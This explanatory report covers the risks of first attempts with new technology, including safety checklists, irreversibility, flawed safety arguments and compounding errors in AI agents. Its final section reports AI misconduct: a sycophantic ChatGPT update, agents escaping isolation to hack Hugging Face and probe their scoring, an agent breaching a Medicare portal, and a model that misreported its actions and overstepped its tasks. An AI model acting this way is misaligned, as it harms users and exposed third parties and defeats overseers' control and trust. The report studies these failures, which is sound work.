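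A better method is to film the ball rolling down the track, stop it at the bottom, and work out its speed from the video. The measured speed includes the effects of spinning, bending and anything else nobody thought of.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of participants succeed, and about half of those succeed by luck. One participant forgot a factor of 2 and happened to get the right answer. About half of those who measured the speed from video succeeded. One group that failed had averaged its measurement with its calculation as a compromise between two members.

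This is very weak evidence that measuring helps. The organiser recalled the success rates from memory in a comment under the post, and the rate for measuring rests on about four cases. Two successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. People who thought of measuring may also have been better at such problems. Some readers thought the rules discouraged rolling the ball to the bottom of the track, so confusion might explain some of the failures. The physics is a stronger reason to prefer measurement here, because the ball lands in the same place every time and its speed at the bottom reflects all the effects of the track.

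### Six conditions to check

These cases, together with the failures of other spacecraft and rockets, suggest six conditions to check before the first attempt with any new technology.

| Condition | What to ask | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable theory | Has the theory correctly predicted how the new parts behave? | Apollo 11's route to the Moon | Castle Bravo's lithium-7 |
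| Parts testable alone | Can builders test each part before relying on it? | The Hiroshima bomb | The N1's engines, some of whose valves worked only once |
| Tests resembling use | Do the tests reproduce the conditions that matter? | Apollo 10's descent towards the Moon | The Ariane 5's navigation unit, which nobody tested on the new trajectory |
| Visible early failures | Will faults show up while they are still cheap to fix? | Webb's torn sunshield and loose screws | Mars Observer's probable leak |
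| Margin for error | Can the system, and the people near it, tolerate a wrong forecast? | Trinity's protection against a much larger blast | Castle Bravo's fallout |
| Time to correct | Can anyone intervene after the attempt begins? | Webb's unfolding | The Mars Polar Lander's descent |

Castle Bravo mainly lacked a reliable theory. Its designers did not know how lithium-7 would behave, and the rest of their knowledge could not make up for this. The test also lacked enough margin to keep the mistake from hurting people. Trinity shows that margin can compensate for a poor forecast, since its theory predicted the yield even less accurately. No one could correct an error in either bomb once the explosion had started, so the designers had to make all corrections beforehand.

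The conditions are a checklist, not a way to calculate the chance of success. They come from a handful of famous cases whose outcomes were already known, and it is easy to look back at a failure and find a condition that was missing. Many new rockets also work on their first flight, some no doubt with less preparation than Apollo 11. A fairer test would be to score many projects before their first attempts and see whether the scores predicted the results.

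Reliable theory is the hardest condition to judge in advance, because Castle Bravo's designers would probably have said they met it. Experts' trust in their theory is therefore not enough evidence that it is reliable. A more useful check is to list everything the forecast depends on and mark each item as measured or assumed. For Castle Bravo, that list would have included the assumption that more than half of the lithium would be inert.

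## What changes when a failure cannot be undone?

People can usually make a new technology safer by trying it, surviving their mistakes and fixing what went wrong. This method doesn't work if one mistake would prevent any further attempts. People then have to decide whether to proceed based on forecasts, which may be wrong. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to take small risks less often, to delay if they can learn something by waiting, and to check safety calculations more than once. It doesn't justify refusing everything that could conceivably end in disaster.

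### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies usually become safer by taking risks and learning from the results. He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with unexpected dangers after they appear). He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

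Wildavsky's main reason was that nobody can tell in advance which imagined dangers are real. Precautions against the wrong ones use up money and attention needed for the real ones. Banning a new technology also leaves people exposed to the hazards it would have reduced. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter about the Three Mile Island accident, he argued that the steam engine would never have survived a demand for guarantees against error. First models are rarely reliable, and with fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from.

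Wildavsky also argued that economic growth makes people safer, because a rich society has more resources to deal with surprises. According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, he pointed out that a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles killed far fewer people than a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the following year. This is mixed evidence for resilience, because sturdier buildings, which are a form of anticipation, may explain some of the difference.

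He inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because society keeps getting safer. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered. Governments that monitored public health also deserve some of the credit. The trend towards greater safety therefore doesn't show which strategy produced it.

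Short reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience only when people can predict a change well and also know what to do about it. This creates a problem when one error would be fatal. A new technology that might destroy a whole society would probably be hard to predict, so Wildavsky's rule would favour resilience, but if the society were destroyed, nobody would be left to recover.

Wildavsky held that a system stays stable because its parts take risks. One company can go bankrupt testing a bad design, and its competitors learn from the result. This argument holds only if the damage stays within the part that took the risk. Wildavsky seems to have recognised this, since his 1979 letter proposed guarding against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils. Wildavsky and Weiner had also written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread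 and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

This exception doesn't make anticipation easier. Martin Katzman, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies without catastrophic consequences, but was difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones. People may therefore have to rely on anticipation where they are worst at it.

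### No chance to learn from the error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. For such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People developed their attitudes toward risk and their institutions for managing it by dealing with repeated disasters, such as epidemics and earthquakes. He argued that existential risks instead require people to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them before anyone has seen the harm.

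Even when the final disaster cannot be undone, people may still learn from smaller failures with similar causes. The false missile warnings of June 1980 revealed a faulty chip without starting a war. How much people can learn from a small failure depends on whether the large one would happen in the same way.

Resilience can also help before a disaster becomes irreversible. Stored food, for example, might let some people survive a catastrophe that would otherwise have killed everyone. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) concluded that risk analysis and resilience are about equally suitable for unlikely catastrophes, partly because people usually know something about a threat.

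### Taking a small risk many times

If each attempt carries an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 attempts is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). If people can recover from a disaster, they can expect about one disaster per 100 attempts and may be able to fix its cause. If they can't, the first disaster ends the series. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts to 1 per cent, they would have to reduce the risk of each attempt to about 1 in 10,000.

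Suppose the attempts continue for ever, with risks *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, each below 1. The chance of surviving them all is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

This is above zero only if the risks add up to a finite number. The proof has two halves:

- Since 1 − *p* is never more than e^(−*p*), the chance of surviving the first *n* attempts is at most e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the first *n* risks. If *S* grows without limit, this chance falls to zero.
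- If the sum is finite, then after some attempt the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of any disaster after that point can't exceed this sum, so the chance of avoiding one is more than one half. The chance of surviving the earlier attempts is also above zero, because there is a limited number of them and none is certain to be fatal.

Eventual failure can therefore be certain even if the risk falls with each attempt. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is 1/(*n* + 1), which falls towards zero. If the risks fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of never failing is one half.

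### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions that can't be reversed, such as developing a natural area. They showed that if people expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has value even for someone who doesn't mind risk, and that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves this value out.

Suppose a council can dam a valley now, decide in ten years, or never build. The dam would bring benefits of £10 million in each of the next two decades. There is a 1 in 4 chance that botanists will discover a plant in the valley during the first decade that is worth £60 million in the second. Otherwise the undammed valley is worth nothing. Flooding it would destroy the plant permanently. Ignoring interest and building costs, the average benefits are:

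| Choice | Calculation | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 10 | £20 million |
| Never build | 1/4 × 60 | £15 million |
| Wait, then decide | 1/4 × 60 + 3/4 × 10 | £22.5 million |

A council that considered only the first two choices would build now. Waiting costs it the £10 million the dam would have earned in the first decade. But one time in four, waiting lets it keep a £60 million plant instead of a £10 million dam. That £50 million gain is worth £12.5 million on average, so waiting is better by £2.5 million.

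If the chance of finding the plant were less than 1 in 5, waiting would cost more than it was worth. The council should also build now if it won't know any more in ten years, since choosing blindly then would bring at most £15 million. Waiting is therefore useful only to the extent that people learn something in the meantime. Wildavsky's argument is strongest here, because people often learn about a technology only by using it. In that case, a small, reversible trial may be better than either building or waiting.

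Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an old dam upstream might burst while the council waits, the council has to compare two permanent losses, and keeping options open is no longer a clear reason to wait.

### When the safety calculation may be wrong

A forecast is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument being sound, the full probability is

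P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which makes the total about 1,000 times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure further would hardly change the total.

An argument can fail because its theory, model or calculations are wrong. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory did not include heating by radioactive decay, which was then unknown. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. Long calculations have many steps where errors can occur. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of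 error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument was flawed. That is far higher than the risk the analysis estimated, which was below two in a billion a year.

That collider's safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the safety case's conclusion still appears to be true.

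The formula also applies to the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated whether nuclear reactions between nitrogen nuclei could spread through the air. They concluded that the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. Bostrom says we now know that ignition was physically impossible, but he still counts the first nuclear explosion as an existential risk, because people have to decide using what they know at the time. The report came a year after that explosion, the Trinity test, so the scientists there had to rely on earlier work.

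If we read the report as an argument that ignition was impossible, P(*X* | *A*) is zero and only the second term is left:

P(ignition) = P(ignition | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk would have been one in a million, or about 2,300 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, the risk would have been one in 10,000, or about 230,000 expected deaths.

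These inputs are guesses, and the chance of ignition given a flaw is the harder one to judge. Most mistakes would not have mattered, because a dangerous one had to make ignition look less likely than it was and be large enough to reverse the balance between energy gained and lost. The risk would also not have accumulated like the 63 per cent risk above, because the doubt was about physics, which is the same for every test. If there was a one in a million chance that a certain kind of explosion could ignite the air, 100 identical explosions would still have carried a total risk of about one in a million, nearly all of it in the first.

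Like a backup part, a second argument can reduce the risk substantially if it is independent of the first. But physicists who share a theory may share its mistakes, just as programmers made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, used three arguments about black holes. The first is that several theories predict that any black holes the collider made would decay at once. The second, which is needed if that prediction is wrong, concerns their electric charge. The third is that cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars if such black holes could grow quickly.

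*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind that safety case spoke of a probability below 10^−40. No argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall estimate. Even if only one such argument in a trillion were flawed, and only one flaw in a trillion led to disaster, the risk would be 10^−24.

### Could this reasoning forbid almost anything?

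Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the Large Hadron Collider would have to be even if its safety case were flawed. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if it is flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody could assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

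A critic might reply that nothing could pass this test, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) connects this objection with "Pascal's mugging", in which someone claims that a disaster would be so large that even a tiny chance of it should decide what we do. Wildavsky made a similar complaint about precaution in general, arguing that the evils that might occur are endless and that guarding against all of them would leave too few resources for the ones that do.

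Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The reasoning therefore matters only where we have some reason to expect one choice to be more dangerous than the other. Taleb and his co-authors limit the precautionary principle in a similar way. They would apply it only to actions whose potential harm could spread through a whole system and involve total, irreversible ruin, and would then put the burden of proof on the people proposing the action.

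This answer works for pencils, but people can still disagree about how good the reason has to be. Physicists had a specific reason to worry about the atmosphere, because fusing nitrogen nuclei can release energy and a bomb would make the air extremely hot. The worry about black holes at the LHC depended on more speculative physics. The same test applies to forbidding a technology. If the technology might have prevented a different catastrophe, the decision should take that into account.

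People can also take a small risk seriously without banning the activity. If a one in a million risk threatens 2.3 billion people, a check that halves it saves 1,150 lives on average, which would justify months of work by several physicists. Dropping a pencil doesn't call for similar work, because there is nothing for the physicists to check.

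## How do errors build up and spread in AI systems?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by writing a program, running it and reading the result. Small errors can make an agent fail at a long task, much as slightly unreliable parts can make a machine fail. But an agent can notice and repair some of its errors, and how often it does so greatly affects whether it succeeds. When several agents work together, one agent's error can become another's input, and agents that use the same model may overlook the same errors.

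### One agent, many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If it notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of completing *n* steps becomes

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))^*n*

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
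|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors can work about ten times as long at the same success rate. Raising its accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would have the same effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow because a gain of less than one percentage point hardly shows on them.

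Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent fixes nine in ten errors but spoils one in 200 correct steps, its chance of completing 100 steps is only 55 per cent.

### A half-life for agents

Researchers rarely know how many steps a real task has, so they measure its length by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a research organisation, uses this measure to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

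The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work (as measured by human time) is the same however far it has got. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. If *T* is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

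*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80 per cent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about 1/70 as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in METR's original study, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data were.

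If the hazard is constant, agents are probably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better in the same data. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then give them a 6 per cent chance of completing a 12-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

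### Does the risk fall as the task goes on?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the timescale. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is only about 15 per cent as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

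Ord was "pretty puzzled" by Claude Opus 4.5. It had an excellent 50 per cent horizon but only an average one at 80 per cent. He expected this gap to give it a *k* as low as a person's, but its estimated *k* was similar to that of other agents. He thought the data for any single model might be too noisy to explain.

The curve doesn't establish that agents become safer once they are well into a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and 8 hours on the easy ones. It succeeds on 45 per cent of two-hour tasks and 36 per cent of four-hour tasks. A constant hazard that matched the two-hour result would give only 20 per cent at four hours, so the hazard appears to fall. But it is constant within every task, and nearly all the agent's successes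 on long tasks are on easy ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, any curve METR fits is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Running the same task twice helps show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the imagined example, the agent succeeds on both runs of a two-hour task 36 per cent of the time, the same rate as for one run of a four-hour task. The rates match whenever the hazard is constant within tasks, whatever the mixture of tasks. If the hazard fell during each task, the single task with the same success rate as two runs would be more than twice as long. If it rose, that task would be less than twice as long.

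Zhao applied this test to METR's records of repeated runs, and the main analyses did not clearly point to a falling hazard for any model. They pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which are less likely to share a technical problem. In the newer data, Zhao could make this comparison for five strong models, and it pointed to a rising hazard for three of them. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the analysis pointed to a rising hazard for none of ten models.

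These results are a good reason to doubt that the hazard falls, but weak evidence that it rises. A four-hour task may be harder than two two-hour tasks because it requires a cleverer idea, rather than because early errors cause later ones. METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations because each task has only one length.

### How long are the horizons now?

Horizons have grown very quickly and become harder to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

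In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements to include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

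An agent with a one-week horizon cannot necessarily be left alone for a week, because the horizon is the task length at which it succeeds only half the time. If the 50 per cent horizon is 40 hours, the 99 per cent horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant hazard, or 2 minutes under a curve with a *k* of 0.6. Much useful work requires success rates this high, but Ord warns that nobody knows which curve to trust at these rates.

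METR's tasks are also easier than real work in some ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limitations that METR had disclosed in its original study: computers could score every task automatically, no task involved other agents, and very few had penalties for mistakes. The last limitation matters most for the build-up of errors, because an agent that can try again after a mistake may look more reliable than it would be where mistakes are permanent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also tested work that requires judgement by having models design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

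Figures from OpenAI's own research work are lower. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading.

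Naam is right that the chart overstates what agents can do unaided in ordinary research. But the growth in OpenAI's figures is not a clean measure of agents' progress either, because its staff choose which tasks to give them and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. The figures also fit poorly with a constant risk of failure across all tasks, under which a 46 per cent success rate would fall to 21 per cent when the length of the task doubles. We would expect this poor fit if agents find some kinds of task much easier than others.

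### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To find out whether early errors cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant 99 per cent accuracy would have had about an even chance of completing 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

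The models might have struggled with the growing length of the conversation, or their own earlier mistakes might have hurt their performance. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain as many wrong answers as they chose. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect on turn 100. They did worse as the number of wrong answers in the record increased.

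Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a record full of mistakes, another mistake is likely. In this report's terms, it is a cascade inside one agent. Making the model larger did not prevent it.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely one. Or they may have started afresh on each turn because the record did not include their earlier reasoning.

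Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of 2025, so current ones may well do better.

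Telling a model to check itself worked less well. Gemma 3 models that rechecked their total on every turn did better at first, but the checking filled their context window and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Deleting older turns from the context helped more, but this is possible only if the agent won't need them later.

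The addition task is artificial, and an agent doing real work can often see that something has gone wrong, for instance because a program crashes. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the set of tasks, resembled self-conditioning. Those judgements are subjective, and because the review covered only failures, it cannot show how often agents made similar mistakes and recovered.

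### Errors passed between agents

Developers sometimes divide a task among several agents, for example by having one plan the work, another do it and a third check it. The checks make this worthwhile. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each introduces an error into 5 per cent of jobs. If no agent catches any errors, 77 per cent of jobs are correct at the end, and that figure keeps falling as the chain gets longer. If each agent catches half of the errors it receives, 91 per cent are correct, and the share with an error never rises above about 10 per cent, however long the chain is.

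Real groups of agents often lack such checks. Cemri and colleagues studied why groups fail in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an early version of the study, which covered 150 tasks and five frameworks (software for running groups of agents). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the study grew to more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks. It sorted 14 kinds of failure into three categories:

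- flaws in the design of the system, such as sending a task to the wrong agent
- misalignment between agents, such as conflicting objectives or a breakdown in communication
- failures to verify the work, which let errors pass along a chain of agents

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same scheme and reports needless repetition of steps at 15.7 per cent, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions at 13.2 per cent, and missing or incorrect verification at 17.3 per cent.

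Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail. In the early version of their paper, they also found that defining the agents' roles more clearly did not solve the problem. Their conclusion about better models is plausible but hard to prove from failures of older models, because a more capable model might ask for missing information or notice another agent's mistake without anyone redesigning the group.

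*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, later agents in a sequence gave a confident answer without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance. In another, agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority that was right. Extra communication can therefore spread errors as well as correct them. These individual cases show that both problems occur, but not how often.

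*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such problems more broadly and also covers how errors spread and how groups recover. It examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Some of these problems may also be common in successful discussions, which would make them poor warning signs.

### Shared models, shared mistakes

One agent can catch another's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes to make agents reliable through redundancy and consensus, but this has the same weakness as voting among copies of a program, which can all make the same error. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among several answers from one model, accuracy improved only slightly.

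Using models from different companies should help, though perhaps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures.

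These correlations probably exaggerate how much the models share, for two reasons. The paper acknowledges that some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Forecasters' errors can also be correlated when the forecasters share no flaw. Suppose two people independently forecast a series of coin tosses, each giving a probability of heads that varies randomly around 50 per cent, typically by 10 points. Both forecasts are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.96.

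Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. A developer therefore can't determine from a single correlation how much safety a second model adds. Measuring how often the second model misses the first one's errors on the work in question would be more useful.

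The case for concern is strongest where systems share components, because a flaw in a shared component can be a common cause of failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models are more similar when they share a developer or a base architecture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues, who measured how far systems with shared pre-trained components reject the same people. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to find a job anywhere, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

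### Does Perrow's theory apply?

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Maas (2018) applied this idea to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* and warned that it is hard to balance caution against performance when a technology spreads rapidly or under competitive pressure. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy also used Perrow's framework in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* and described today's AI systems as highly complex and becoming more so.

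Groups of agents seem to be interactively complex. They communicate in ordinary language, so almost any message or document can affect what an agent does next, and designers can't list all the effects in advance. Agents may also find ways to interact that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

How tightly coupled AI systems are depends on what people let them do. An agent that suggests a change to a program and waits for a programmer's approval leaves time to catch a mistake. If the same agent can change a live service immediately, and other agents act on the result within seconds, there may be no time to catch it. Designers can loosen the coupling, as they can in air traffic control, but waiting for approval gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

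Perrow's theory can make preventable accidents look inevitable, which is a good objection to using it here. *Machine Failing* (2024) discusses an American Patriot missile battery that failed in 1991 to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists understood the fault and had already written a correction. They had not treated it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

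Many failures of AI agents look more like this than like Three Mile Island. Developers know that agents repeat steps and accept unchecked evidence, and they can test for both. Perrow's usual defence, that avoidable mistakes are not system accidents, applies here too. But we still don't know how many failures would remain once developers had dealt with the known ones. Cemri and colleagues classify failures by what went wrong, not by whether anyone could have foreseen it, so their categories don't settle the question.

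## What happened when new AI systems failed in use?

Developers can often withdraw a faulty AI model within days, but that does not undo what the model has already done. OpenAI replaced a faulty ChatGPT update about five days after starting to release it in April 2025. In 2026, the company took up to 54 days to notice that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website, and another 29 days to tell the government. By then the agent had long since finished, so OpenAI could not have stopped the hack by withdrawing it.

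### Four failures

In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,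 and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Most already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found those answers. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to learn how the scoring worked, but this did not improve their scores.

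In the Australian case, a single agent was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

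OpenAI caught the fourth failure before release. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model sometimes misreported its own actions and went beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised.

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | GPT-6.1 Astra |
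|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence | Good test results, but some testers had doubts | Forbidden messages and internet access from May | None made public | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety evaluations |
| Who first noticed the failure | Users and OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI, in internal tests |
| Time to notice | Up to 3 days | Up to 5 days | Up to 54 days | Before release |
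| What people could reverse | The update | The agents' access | The weakness in the portal | Nothing needed reversing |
| What they could not | Anything users had already done on the model's advice | The exposure of private data | The disclosure of non-public files | The delay |

### What the tests measured

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, which turned out to be the problem with its GPT-4o update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

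Testing the update on more users would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its user trials relied on the same kind of rating. The trials therefore shared a weakness with the training, just as the Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the main one. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone.

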